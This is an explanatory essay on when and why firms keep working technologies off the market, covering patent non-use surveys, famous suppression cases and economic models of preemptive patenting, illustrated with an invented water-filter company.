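# When Firms Choose to Keep a Working Technology off the Market

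## What counts as withholding a working technology?

A firm withholds a technology when it has something that works well enough to sell and chooses to keep it off the market. The idea has a long popular history. Saunders (2002), in *Patent Nonuse and the Role of Public Interest*, opens with a character in Jack Kerouac's *On the Road* who rants about tyres that never blow up and a gum that prevents cavities for life, both supposedly hidden by manufacturers. Economists have tended to be more sceptical. Armen Alchian and William Allen, in a book that Saunders cites, called patent suppression "a commonplace of modern folklore". There are some documented cases, in industries from caviar to cars, but far more inventions go unsold because they cost too much or came too early, so we need a definition to tell the two groups apart.

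### Three tests

A firm withholds a working technology only if buyers would pay enough to cover the cost of supplying it (the market test), the firm could lawfully sell it (the legal test), and the firm decides not to sell it (the decision test).

Brook, an invented company, sells water filters for kitchen taps. A household replaces the $10 cartridge every two months, and each cartridge costs Brook $4 to make. Brook's laboratory then builds a cartridge that lasts ten years. The first version fails the market test because it costs $260 to make and few households will pay more than $200 at once for a filter. Brook has an ordinary commercial reason to leave it in the laboratory, so this doesn't count as withholding a working technology.

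Suppose the engineers get the cost down to $80. Brook could then sell the filter for $200 and make $120. But a household that buys it would stop buying the old cartridges, sixty of them over ten years, on which Brook would have earned $360. Ignoring interest, Brook is $240 better off keeping the new filter in the laboratory. This gives Brook a motive to withhold the filter, but the filter still passes the market test, which compares the cost of supplying the new product with what people would pay and leaves out the damage to the firm's older products. An executive who says that a product "made no business sense" may mean either that it failed this test or that it would have reduced profits from older products.

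The cheaper filter can still fail the legal test. It might release a silver compound that the health authority bans from drinking water, or a rival might hold a patent on the resin and refuse to license it. Even if the ban suits Brook, the filter is out of the shops because of the ban, not because Brook chose to withhold it.

A case fails the decision test when the firm neglected the technology rather than chose to withhold it. A laboratory may write up its result, but then the head of research retires, a reorganisation closes the group, and nobody with the power to launch a product ever reads the report. The line between neglect and choice can be thin. A sensible place to draw it is the point at which someone who could launch the product knows that it works and does nothing with it.

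The market test also depends on what a firm could know at the time and how it imagined selling the product. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes the Xerox 914, an office copier that printed on plain paper. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to partner with its maker, a small firm then named Haloid. The machine cost about $2,000 to build, when typical office copiers sold for $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day. Arthur D. Little, the consultancy that studied the copier for IBM, concluded that it had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market". Haloid launched it alone in 1959 and leased it instead of selling it, charging $95 a month for the first 2,000 copies and four cents per additional copy. Customers averaged 2,000 copies a day. By 1972 the $30 million company had grown to $2.5 billion in revenue.

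Kodak, General Electric and IBM passed up the copier because they judged that it would be unprofitable, in IBM's case after a careful study. They missed out on a fortune, but they were not withholding the technology. When the question is why a firm acted as it did, the market test must use the firm's own honest estimate of demand, even if it proved badly wrong.

In the legal literature, *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) addresses patented technology that an owner or licensee holds back to stifle competition, as opposed to inventions left unused on sound business judgment. Withholding, as used here, also includes unpatented technology and any motive, including fear of a lawsuit or of what buyers might do with the product. Ruth Rasch, whose 1960 dissertation Saunders quotes, considered two definitions and rejected both as too broad. The first counted an invention as suppressed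 if its owner left it unused and others would have used it but for the patent. That would include a firm still working on its invention while a rival wanted to use it. The second required only that something better than the current technology was available and unused, so it would include cases where nobody had chosen to withhold anything.

### Four forms of withholding

Withholding can be partial or temporary, but in permanent suppression the product never reaches the market. According to Saunders, the Romanoff Caviar Company developed a synthetic caviar as a defence against a similar Soviet product. It would have sold for a quarter of the price of real caviar, but Romanoff apparently never marketed it because it did not want to compete with itself. This account is uncertain because its source is a single magazine item from 1976.

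A firm that delays a technology does launch it, but later than the technology allowed. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers' trade association, alleging that its members had conspired to hold back pollution controls for cars. In the settlement, the carmakers agreed to license their pollution-control patents royalty-free. Delay is easy to confuse with ordinary development, because someone can argue that any product should have launched sooner.

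A firm can also withhold a technology by selling it only to customers it selects, as the AI developer Anthropic did in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Everyone else goes without, but they and the firm's rivals learn that the technology exists. A high price alone does not count as withholding, because anyone with enough money can still buy the product.

The remaining form is using the technology only inside the firm. Ethernet, a method of linking computers within a building, was running inside Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center by 1975, according to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom. Xerox first offered customers a system built on it in 1979, the year Ethernet's inventor, Robert Metcalfe, left and founded 3Com to sell it more widely. It is doubtful that those four years count as withholding. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe Metcalfe as impatient with Xerox's "indecision", so the case seems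 to fail the decision test. There were also hardly any personal computers to connect yet.

Purely internal use is not rare. In *Win, lose or draw?*, Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) surveyed American inventors about the fate of their patents. Among the uncommercialised patents for which the inventors gave reasons, about 18 percent were serving as research tools for developing other technologies. Walsh and colleagues count using an invention to manufacture goods for sale as commercial use. The public benefits from such an invention through the goods, even if the firm doesn't sell the invention itself.

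### Patents, incumbents, entrants and substitutes

Much of the evidence on withholding concerns patents, because they leave a public record. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a patent lets its owner exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. It does not give the owner the right to make or sell the invention. The owner must still obey all other laws to do so, and may need permission from people who hold earlier patents.

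Amgen held the major patents on the anaemia drug erythropoietin. A scientist at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory found a protein that kept the drug in the body for longer, so that patients would need less of it, and the laboratory obtained a patent on the discovery in 1997. It still could not bring a treatment to patients without Amgen's consent. According to the laboratory's licensing officer, whose unofficial account Saunders quotes, Amgen was not interested because the protein would shrink its sales, and other drug companies stayed away because they would have had to combine the protein with Amgen's drug.

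A patent does not oblige its owner to use the invention. The owner can exclude others from using it either way. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1908, when it treated a patent like any other property, which an owner may use or not use "without question of motive". The owner does have to pay maintenance fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant, so if an old patent is still in force, somebody usually thought it was worth the money.

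An unused patent is one whose invention the owner does not sell, use in production or license. Saunders collected estimates that put the share of unused patents between 40 and 90 percent. A patent can go unused for any of the reasons that the first version of Brook's filter failed, so even a precise figure would be weak evidence of how often firms withhold working technologies. A firm can also keep an invention as a trade secret instead of patenting it. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it. It does not protect the firm against a rival who works out the same thing independently, and it does not appear in any public register.

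Whether a firm gains by holding back a technology depends heavily on who else could serve its customers. Brook is an incumbent, a firm already selling in the market. An entrant, a firm new to the market, would have no cartridge sales to lose if it had the ten-year filter, so it would take the $120. Saunders and Levine argue more generally that dominant firms gain little by introducing an invention immediately unless their competitors do the same.

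A substitute is another product that gives the buyer much the same thing, such as bottled water or a rival's long-life filter based on different chemistry. Substitutes limit what any single patent can hold back, so a firm may patent them as well. Walsh and colleagues note that du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon in the 1940s to protect the original.

### Why the famous cases mislead

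Kodak's digital camera and AT&T's magnetic recording are famous because digital cameras and tape recorders later sold in enormous numbers. If both had flopped, few people would tell the story. Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. In one standard experiment, two groups watch the same football match, but only one sees the ending. Both groups estimate the home team's chances, and researchers ask the group that saw the ending to answer as if they did not know the result. The gap between the two groups' estimates measures the bias.

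Roese and Vohs add that a better story produces a stronger bias, and a giant company hiding the technology of the future makes a very good story. The fact-checking site Snopes rates the popular version of the Kodak story a mixture of true and false, partly because the 1975 prototype was not ready to sell.

The known cases of withheld technology are also a biased sample, because shelved inventions that would have failed anyway drop out of view. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* describes the same bias in books and the business press, which dwell on successful organisations and so lead observers to draw false lessons from the survivors. Thirty-five companies took technology out of Xerox's laboratories over two decades. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe six of them, four of which created significant value, and say that the six are not a representative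 sample. Chesbrough does not think Xerox's managers were fools, though someone who had heard only of winners such as 3Com and Adobe probably would. In a passage quoted in Digital Tonto's *We Need to Rethink the Myth of Macintosh and Xerox PARC*, he calls the success of some of these companies "largely unforeseen—and unforeseeable".

Even deliberate attempts to collect cases run into this problem. Saunders and Levine found about forty documented instances of suppression and studied twenty closely, hoping to build a model that would predict when it happens. They gave up because the cases involved dozens of factors that varied with the context. They had expected radical inventions to be suppressed more often, but found inventions of every type. The more serious problem is that they did not try to establish whether the technologies were any good or would have sold. Their examples include a 1936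 carburettor that supposedly let a car travel more than 200 miles on a gallon of fuel, which ordinary petrol cars do not approach ninety years later.

Howells (2005), in *Are Patents used to Suppress Useful Technology?*, re-examined the historical cases that scholars cite most often, including radio and the Wright brothers' wing patent, and concluded that most claims of deliberate suppression misread the evidence. He found practical problems in running a patent system instead. His argument is about patents, so it doesn't address cases like Romanoff's caviar, where the firm's motive had nothing to do with patent law.

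Secrecy also hides real cases. If a firm has a good technology but patents nothing and tells nobody, there is no case for anyone to study, and Saunders and Levine concede that suppression is extremely difficult to detect while it is happening. The list of known cases therefore includes some that do not belong and omits an unknown number that do, and nobody can say which error is larger.

### What each kind of evidence can show

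Surveys of inventors are the best remedy for selection bias because they start from a sample of patents, which includes failures as well as successes. Walsh and colleagues surveyed inventors four to seven years after the patent applications, asking why any unused invention had gone unused, and 1,919 responded. More than half of the unused patents fitted more than one category of reason. Motives at the time of filing would have been a poor guide to whether a patent would be used, since 59 percent of the patents that firms had filed with a strong wish to block rivals ended up in commercial use. But inventors may not know what became of their inventions, especially in large firms. The survey also covered only inventions with patent filings in the United States, Europe and Japan, so it left out cheaper patents and all trade secrets.

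Internal memos come closest to meeting the decision test because they can show who knew what, and when. Without the Arthur D. Little report, IBM's refusal of the copier would look merely stupid. But memos survive by luck or come out in lawsuits, where litigants look for the ones that help their side, and one marketing manager's memo doesn't establish the firm's reason. A full internal audit is better evidence than a striking memo because it includes the ordinary cases. AT&T audited more than 9,000 patents in the 1930s, and Walsh and colleagues report that almost half were in commercial use and about 70 percent of the others had simply failed.

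Project data, such as a register of drugs in development that records when each one reached each stage, cover many firms. Researchers can use them to compare projects that changed owners with similar ones that did not, and see which stopped sooner. The data rarely show why work stopped, and a project that ended early never reached the market test.

For recent cases, a company's public statement may be the only evidence. It can show that the firm made a decision, and it commits the firm to a reason, but it can't prove that the reason was the real one. A product can be both unsafe and bad for the firm's existing sales, and the firm will naturally mention the safety problem. The stated reason can be tested by seeing what the firm does once the obstacle is gone. If Brook says it is holding back its filter because of the silver compound, it ought to release the filter once a silver-free resin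 is available at the same cost.

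## How many patented inventions go unused, and why?

In three large surveys of inventors, between 36 and 45 percent of patents were still unused several years after the application. Most of these inventions had failed, or their owners were still looking for a use for them. Only a small share went unused purely because the owner wanted to block rivals, and not all of those were working technologies that customers had to do without.

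### Three surveys

Patent offices record who owns an invention but not whether anyone uses it, so researchers have to ask inventors. *Everything you Always Wanted to Know About Inventors (But Never Asked)* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of the inventors of 9,017 European patents from the mid-1990s in six countries. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports the successor survey, which ran between 2009 and 2011 and received 22,567 usable responses from Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States about European applications from 2003 to 2005. Walsh and colleagues drew their American sample from patents of 2000 to 2003. Of the 1,739 responses they had from inventors who worked in firms, 1,618 made clear whether anyone had used the invention.

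All three surveys use nearly the same definition of an unused patent as the one given earlier.

| Survey | Used | Unused, with a blocking purpose | Unused, no blocking purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuri and colleagues | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Walsh and colleagues | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Torrisi and colleagues | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The true share of unused patents is probably higher, because all three samples lean towards valuable patents. Walsh and colleagues included only inventions whose owners had paid to file in three jurisdictions. Giuri and colleagues oversampled patents that later patents had cited or that competitors had formally opposed, although they report that correcting for this changed little. Torrisi and colleagues left withdrawn and rejected applications out of their main analysis, and owners had used only half of those. They also kept only 8,144 of 18,628 responses from company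 inventors, losing many because inventors skipped the questions about use or answered "don't know".

These patents are now more than twenty years old, but the newest figure is similar. *"China Patent Survey Report 2025" released* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that China's patent office found companies had "industrialised" 54.0 percent of their invention patents in 2025, up 0.7 percentage points in a year. "Industrialised" roughly means that the owner has put the invention into production, so the comparison with the older surveys is loose.

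*A Data Snapshot of China's Special Action Plan for Patent Commercialization*, from the Chinese patent office (CNIPA), reports a rate of only 10.1 percent for Chinese universities. Universities have no product sales to protect, so most of their unused patents must go unused for other reasons. CNIPA also judged that 680,000 patents held by universities and research institutes had strong commercial potential. About 80,000 went into production between 2023 and 2025. CNIPA is charged with promoting commercialisation and may overestimate that potential, but clearly many inventions that look useful don't get made.

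### The reasons inventors gave

Inventors in the American survey could select more than one reason for non-use, and 625 gave at least one. The most common reason, given by 48 percent, was that the firm was still exploring the commercial possibilities. About 35 percent said that the patent blocked other firms from patenting something similar, and 24 percent said that it stopped rivals from inventing around the firm's products. Thirty percent said that a change in the technology or the market had made the invention less valuable, and 21 percent said that the firm had cut back the invention's line of business.

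Walsh and colleagues sorted these answers into three overlapping groups. Of the unused patents, 67 percent were prospective, meaning the owner might still use them, 55 percent had failed, and 38 percent were preemptive, meaning the owner held them to block others.

The groups add up to far more than 100 percent because one patent can serve several purposes. Suppose Brook, the invented filter company, patents a ceramic cartridge for household taps. Households turn out not to want it, but Brook's engineers think restaurants might, and the patent keeps a competitor from selling anything similar. An inventor at Brook could tick a box from each group, as inventors did for about one in ten of the unused patents. Purposes also change over time. A firm may patent something it intends to sell, find that the market has disappeared, and keep the patent because it still blocks a rival.

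The estimate of blocking depends heavily on how this overlap is treated. About 17 percent of all the patents in the survey were unused and at least partly preemptive, but only 3 percent were purely preemptive. Neither figure measures withholding. The 17 percent is too broad because nearly half of those patents (111 of 240) had also failed. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 9 percent, and the owners of most of the remaining patents still had some prospect of using the invention. The 3 percent may be too narrow, because a firm that has privately decided to withhold a product can claim for years to be exploring it.

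Of the inventions that owners no longer had any prospect of using, 82 percent went unused at least partly because of failure. A mid-twentieth-century study that Walsh and colleagues cite put the share at over 80 percent. So firms usually give up on a patented invention because it wasn't worth pursuing.

### Two meanings of "sleeping patent"

In older writing, a sleeping patent is any unused patent. Torrisi and colleagues, like Giuri and colleagues, use the term only for unused patents that the owner did not file to block competitors. Of the patents in the table's last row, 39 percent were sleeping under the older definition and 13 percent under the newer one.

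Palomeras (2003), in *Sleeping Patents*, defines a sleeping patent more strictly, as one that the owner knowingly leaves unused both commercially and strategically. Palomeras counts holding a patent until the market becomes clearer as a strategic use, so that patent is not asleep. Yet the same paper illustrates how common sleeping patents are with a report that IBM, Philips and Siemens used only about 40 percent of their portfolios, a figure based on the old definition. Claims that most corporate patents are asleep often rest on switching between definitions in this way. From here on, "sleeping" has the newer meaning, unused and with no blocking purpose.

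### Why a motive for filing is a poor measure

The 26 percent in the table is based on why firms filed for patents, not why they left them unused, so as evidence that firms shelve inventions to block rivals it is weaker than it looks. Torrisi and colleagues asked how important blocking competitors had been as a reason for filing, on a scale from 1 to 5, and classed every unused patent that scored 4 or 5 as "strategic non-use". An invention that flopped therefore counts as strategic if blocking competitors had been an important reason for patenting it. This motive was very common, with 67 percent of all the patents scoring 4 or 5.

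Patents that firms filed to block rivals go unused about as often as other patents, which suggests that blocking is not a major cause of non-use. The published shares imply that 39 percent of the patents with a strong blocking motive were unused, against 40 percent of the rest. The rates are also close at companies with at least 250 employees (43 and 45 percent) and at those with fewer than 100 (24 and 23 percent). We would see about 26 percent "strategic non-use" even if blocking had nothing to do with whether firms used their inventions.

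This finding doesn't prove that blocking never keeps an invention off the market. Firms may be keenest to block rivals around their best inventions, which they are also more likely to sell, and the two effects could cancel out. But the finding is a good reason to prefer the figures from Walsh and colleagues, who asked directly why patents went unused. Giuri and colleagues also relied on the motive for filing, and classed 14 percent of university patents as unused blocking patents, although universities have no competitors in a product market.

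Inventors who are asked directly why an invention went unused may not know, because managers may have shelved it without involving them. In both 2016 studies, inventors in larger firms were more likely to answer "don't know". It is reassuring that they felt free to say so, but the information is therefore poorest for the firms that report the most blocking. Pride may also affect the answers, as only 7 percent of inventors blamed the low technical level of their own invention.

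Giuri and colleagues checked inventors' estimates of patent value against managers' estimates for 354 French patents. The inventors' estimates were slightly higher, mainly in large firms. The check covered only value, so it does not show whether inventors were right about why a firm never used a patent.

### Are unused patents worthless?

Withholding would hardly matter if nearly all unused patents were worthless. Most patents, used or not, are worth fairly little. Inventors in the survey by Giuri and colleagues valued about 68 percent of their patents at under €1 million and only 7 percent at more than €10 million. Giuri and colleagues suspect that large firms' unused patents are often minor inventions. A company that already employs patent specialists can file one more application cheaply, so it patents things a small firm would not. The researchers also say a marginal patent may be worth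 more to a large firm, which can use it to keep entrants out.

Palomeras argues that sleeping, or unused, patents are better than their reputation. The evidence comes from yet2.com, a website where companies offered technologies for licence or sale. Palomeras compared 955 chemical and biotechnology patents that 101 firms had listed there with 18,876 other patents from the same firms. After adjusting for age, Palomeras found that later patents cited the listed ones about as often as the others. Citations are a common measure of an invention's importance. The listed patents also made broader claims and drew on earlier work from a wider range of fields, which Palomeras reads as a sign of originality.

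A firm lists a patent when it thinks somebody might buy it, so the website leaves out patents that firms think nobody would buy. The comparison group of supposedly active patents must also include many sleeping ones, because the listed patents were about 1.5 percent of what these firms held in the two fields, while the surveys suggest that well over a tenth of large firms' patents are sleeping. Palomeras has good evidence that some shelved patents are as important as the average patent in the same firm, but this is weak evidence about the typical shelved patent.

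Walsh and colleagues found that inventions ranked higher in technical significance were more likely to be in commercial use and less likely to be preemptive or failed. They suggest that a firm with several solutions to the same problem sells the best one and keeps patents on the "also ran" solutions to protect it. The inventors ranked their own inventions years later, so hindsight may have made the successful ones seem more significant than they had at the time.

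Torrisi and colleagues used measures from patent records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Sleeping patents belonged to smaller families of related applications, which suggests that their owners expected less from them. Unused blocking patents had more of the references that examiners attach when earlier work casts doubt on an invention's novelty. But patents with many potential applications were more likely to be sleeping patents, much as Palomeras found, perhaps because a general technology costs a lot to adapt to each use. Unused patents generally seem to be worth less than used ones, though some are valuable.

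### Large firms and effective patents

In Torrisi and colleagues' survey, companies with fewer than 100 employees used 77 percent of their patents, and companies with at least 250 used 56 percent. Unused blocking patents made up 30 percent of the large companies' patents and 15 percent of the small companies', but the large companies also had more sleeping patents (14 against 9 percent). These figures alone don't rule out that large companies are simply worse at using what they invent.

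Regressions by Walsh and colleagues point more specifically to blocking. Holding industry conditions and the quality of the invention constant, they estimated that patents at firms with more than 500 employees were 12 percentage points more likely to go unused for preemptive reasons than patents at smaller firms. They were only about 2 points more likely to have failed or to still be a prospect (2 points each). A plausible reason is that a large firm has more sales for a blocking patent to protect.

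Preemptive non-use was also more common in industries where patents were more effective. Walsh and colleagues measured effectiveness using an earlier survey that asked firms what share of their new products patents had helped to protect. The probability of preemptive non-use was 12 percentage points higher in the industries with the most effective patents than in those with the least effective, and it rose by about 4 points across the middle half of the range.

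Walsh and colleagues argue that stronger patents can make additional ones more valuable. They compare a patent to a wall around an area of technology. If a more effective patent is a wall that is harder to break through, the areas just outside stay open to rivals, and each additional patent there becomes worth more. One patent would be enough if effectiveness instead meant a wall around a larger area.

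The two studies disagree about medicines. Torrisi and colleagues found more strategic non-use in pharmaceuticals and cosmetics than in most other fields. In the American survey, only 26 percent of unused pharmaceutical patents were at least partly preemptive, compared with 47 percent in other chemicals, and 70 percent of the unused pharmaceutical patents were still prospects. These pharmaceutical figures are rough because the sample included only 27 such patents. Still, the results may conflict because the teams measured blocking differently. Drugs take many years to develop, and if a drug's maker filed the patent partly to keep competitors away, Torrisi and colleagues would count it as strategic non-use while the drug was still in trials.

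In industries where competitors were slow to respond to a new product, 45 percent of unused patents were at least partly preemptive, compared with 34 percent where competitors responded quickly. When a product will soon be obsolete, firms have less reason to protect it with patents they don't use.

### Why more competition goes with more blocking

Walsh and colleagues found more preemptive non-use in industries where more firms could quickly respond to a new product with one of their own. Saunders, by contrast, argued that competition should make suppression rarer, because a firm gains little by withholding an invention if rivals can bring out something similar anyway.

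Walsh and colleagues argue that most preemptive patents protect something the firm already sells. Suppose Brook has launched its ten-year filter, and its chemists know two other resins that would work almost as well. Brook would have little reason to patent those resins if nobody else could make such a filter, but a very good reason if five chemical companies were looking for a way around its main patent. Brook may also want patents it can use to countersue if one of the five accuses it of infringement. The link between competition and preemptive patents disappeared when Walsh and colleagues compared preemptive patents only with licensed ones. They take this as a sign that blocking mainly supports products the firm makes itself.

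Brook would be withholding the other two filters if they could be sold at a profit. But its customers can already buy a filter that does the same job, so they mainly lose the lower price a competitor might have offered. This is very different from hiding a ten-year filter to keep selling two-month cartridges.

In the American study, the probability of commercial use was about 25 percentage points lower in the most competitive industries than in the least competitive ones. Preemptive non-use accounted for only 5 of those points, and failed and prospective patents accounted for the other 20. Competition seems mostly to leave firms with inventions that they cannot sell, or cannot sell yet.

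Torrisi and colleagues measured competition differently, by asking inventors whether they had known of others competing for the same patent. With one known competitor, commercial use was 8 percentage points more likely. With several, strategic non-use was 3 points more likely and sleeping patents were 4 points less likely, but the rate of commercial use did not change significantly. Having several competitors therefore did not clearly leave more inventions unused, but mainly raised the share of unused ones that counted as strategic. An inventor who remembers racing several rivals will naturally say that blocking them was important.

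These surveys do not compare each unused invention with what its owner was selling at the time, so we cannot tell from them whether the owner was blocking substitutes for a good product or holding back a better one.

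## When does leaving an invention unused pay better than selling it?

An established firm earns more by leaving an invention unused when the invention would displace a profitable product and nobody else could sell anything like it. If either condition fails, launching usually pays better. Even a firm with no old product to protect may gain by waiting, because it cannot recover the cost of an unsuccessful launch. Support for these claims comes mostly from simple economic models, along with one careful measurement from the hard disk industry.

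### What an incumbent loses by replacing its own product

*Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compared what a monopolist and a competitive industry stand to gain from a cheaper way of making the same product. Suppose an item costs $60 to make, and buyers want 100 items a day minus one for every dollar of the price. A monopolist does best by charging $80, selling 20 items a day for a profit of $400. In a competitive industry, firms undercut each other until the price reaches $60, at which point buyers take 40 items a day and no firm makes a profit.

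Now somebody patents a process that cuts the cost to $40. The monopolist would lower its price to $70, sell 30 items and earn $900 a day. If the industry is competitive, an outside inventor can license the process to all the firms for $20 an item. (At any higher royalty they would go back to the old process.) They still sell 40 items at $60, and the inventor collects $800. The monopolist earns more than the inventor, but it was already earning $400, so the process is worth only $500 to it.

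If the process cut the cost to $10, the best monopoly price would be $55. That is below the old cost of $60, so firms using the old process could not compete. Economists call such an invention drastic. The monopolist and the inventor would each earn $2,025 a day, but the monopolist would gain $400 less because it already earned that much with the old process. Arrow proved that the monopolist always gains less than the inventor, and that the difference grows with the cost saving until it equals the monopolist's old profit.

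An incumbent gains less than an entrant from a new product because the product displaces the incumbent's own sales. The economist Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect, according to Gilbert's survey *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* (2006).

The replacement effect doesn't by itself explain why a firm would shelve a finished invention. Arrow studied how much firms would invest in research, and his monopolist would use the cheaper process once it was available, because it would earn $900 instead of $400. An incumbent has a reason to shelve an invention only if using it would leave the firm worse off. That can happen when the launch is expensive, or when the new product earns less than the sales it displaces, as with Brook's ten-year filter.

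The answer is also less clear for new products than for new processes. A firm that finds a cheaper process has no further use for the old one, but it can sell an old product alongside a new one. Brook might sell a premium filter to households that care about taste and keep the cheap cartridge for everyone else, which an entrant with only the premium filter could not do. Gilbert describes a 1998 model by Greenstein and Ramey in which every buyer prefers the new product, but the monopolist can still gain more from it than an entrant would, because it can use the two products to charge different buyers different prices. *Product Innovation Incentives* also finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse for new products. The ranking is most reliable when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

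### Buying a patent in order not to use it

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) and reached a very different result. In their model, as Gilbert later summarised it, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent, and the firm that spends more is certain to win it.

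Suppose Brook's present filters will earn $100 million over the life of a patent on a new filter. The new filter would replace them and earn $110 million, but it would cost $20 million to launch. That would leave Brook with $90 million, so it would not launch the filter. A rival that got the patent would launch it, since the rival has no existing filter sales to lose. The rival would earn $40 million after its own costs, and its competition would cut Brook's earnings to $45 million.

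| Owner of the patent | New filter | Brook earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook | Unused | $100 million | nothing |
| Brook | Launched | $90 million | nothing |
| Rival | Launched | $45 million | $40 million |

Brook would lose $55 million if the rival got the patent, so it will pay up to that amount. The rival will pay at most $40 million, so Brook wins the patent for a little over $40 million and leaves the filter unused. Brook ends up almost $15 million better off than if it had let the rival have the patent.

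More generally, let M be the incumbent's profit if it keeps the market to itself, D its profit after entry, and E the entrant's profit. The incumbent will pay up to M − D and the entrant up to E, so the incumbent outbids the entrant whenever M − D > E. This is the same as M > D + E, which means the incumbent earns more alone than the two firms earn together after entry. Here M is 100 and D + E is 85.

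A monopolist often earns more than competing firms would earn together, because competition pushes prices down and customers keep part of what a single seller would have collected. Drastic inventions are an exception. An entrant could earn as much from one as the monopolist could, so the two would bid the same amount for it.

The condition M > D + E determines who gets the patent, but whether the filter is then sold depends on whether launching it would raise the owner's profit. Brook buys the patent because the condition holds, and shelves it because it would earn $90 million by launching the filter, less than the $100 million it earns already. Another incumbent that wins a patent in this model may well use it.

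### How easily the answer changes

If the new filter would earn $130 million instead of $110 million, Brook would launch it, because the $110 million left after the launch cost is more than the $100 million from the old filters. Launching pays better only when the new filter would earn more than $120 million, the old earnings plus the launch cost. An incumbent monopolist should therefore shelve modest improvements and sell large ones, contrary to the popular idea that firms hide their most revolutionary inventions.

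Persson, Norbäck and Olofsson (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Acquisition for Sleep*, using a more complete model. Several incumbents bid for an entrepreneur's patented process, and the winner must pay a fixed cost to use it. An incumbent buys the patent and shelves it only if the process saves little. When the saving is somewhat larger, the entrepreneur keeps the patent and enters the market, because the entrepreneur's profit from entry grows faster than the incumbents' loss. When the saving is larger still, an incumbent buys the patent and uses it. The model covers cheaper processes in an industry where all firms sell an identical product, so it is only a rough guide to new products such as Brook's filter.

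The number of ways into the market matters even more. Suppose chemists know two resins that would make equally good long-life filters, and it would cost Brook $40 million to block each one. Blocking only one would waste money, because the rival would use the other. Blocking both would cost $80 million and save only $55 million, so Brook would do better to leave both patents alone. Du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon, which it could hardly have done at anything like these prices. A firm can block many routes only if each one is cheap to block, for instance because its own chemists find them while working on the main product.

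Gilbert lists several other assumptions behind the result. The patent must give perfect protection, so that the new product competes only with the old one. The incumbent must also be the only firm in the old market. If many firms already compete there, one more makes little difference to any of them, so each gains little by keeping an entrant out. Gilbert cites a 1985 model by John Vickers in which, for a small enough cost saving, an entrant will outbid the existing firms.

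These conditions are hard to meet, so it is not surprising that only 3 percent of the patents in the American inventor survey went unused purely to block rivals.

### When a rival will launch anyway

Brook holds back its filter to protect $100 million of earnings. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to launch its own equally good filter, which Brook cannot block. Brook can no longer earn the $100 million, whatever it does. If it sticks to its old filters, it will earn $45 million.

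Suppose that Brook, with its better-known brand, could earn $70 million by selling the new filter in competition with the rival's. After the $20 million launch cost, it would have $50 million, which is $5 million more than it would earn from the old filters. If Brook had the market to itself, launching the same filter at the same cost would leave it $10 million worse off. The new filter must therefore earn more than $120 million to be worth launching without a rival, but only more than $65 million if a rival is coming.

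Brook will rarely be certain about the rival's plans. Suppose the rival will launch with probability q whatever Brook does. Launching then brings Brook an average of 90 − 40q, in millions, and holding back brings 100 − 55q. The two are equal when q is two-thirds, so Brook should hold back if it thinks the rival is less likely than that to launch, and otherwise launch. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the example shows that an incumbent can reasonably change its mind because of news about a competitor, even if it has learned nothing new about its own product.

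A rival's launch removes the reason to protect the old sales, but the incumbent may still not follow, because competition also lowers what the new filter can earn. If Brook could earn only $60 million with it against the rival, it would stay with its old filters and let their sales decline. Entrants may be able to exploit this. *Disruptive Timing* describes a model in which an entrant can delay the incumbent's switch to a new technology, or deter it altogether, by choosing when to enter.

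### Patents can change hands, and research can fail

The 1982 model soon attracted two important objections. In one, a *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) argued that the result depends on an unstated assumption that firms cannot sell a patent after winning it. Salant showed that if firms can trade patents, the firm that can develop the technology more cheaply always wins the race, and preemptive patenting never occurs.

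Suppose Brook would need to spend $50 million to develop the new filter and the rival only $30 million. If the winner cannot resell the patent, Brook can afford to spend the $50 million because winning is worth $55 million to it. The rival will not spend more than $40 million, so Brook wins even though it is the less efficient developer.

Now suppose the rival wins but can sell the patent to Brook. Together, the two firms earn $85 million if they compete and $100 million if one of them owns both products, so a deal creates $15 million to share. If they split it equally, the rival gets $47.5 million for its patent and Brook ends up with $52.5 million. Winning the race is then worth only $47.5 million more to Brook than losing it, so Brook should not spend $50 million to win. Winning is also worth $47.5 million to the rival. The two values match however the firms divide the $15 million, so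 the firm with the lower development cost will win.

Salant's objection is a good one, but it changes who does the research more than what customers can buy. After the deal, Brook owns both filters and still earns more by leaving the new one unused. Salant notes that one firm ends up with the whole market, and that the entrant could just as well be that firm if it bought out the incumbent. The entrant would then face the same figures as Brook and would shelve its own invention. The new filter could still reach the shops if the firms failed to agree on a price or a competition authority stopped the deal.

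The other objection is that Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent can be sure of the patent if it spends enough, whereas in most research more money only improves the chance of success. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when discovery is random and the winner captures enough of the market, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, so its own research tends to end them sooner, while the challenger has no such profits to lose. In a related model with a series of inventions, Reinganum found that each monopolist is "soon overthrown by a more inventive challenger".

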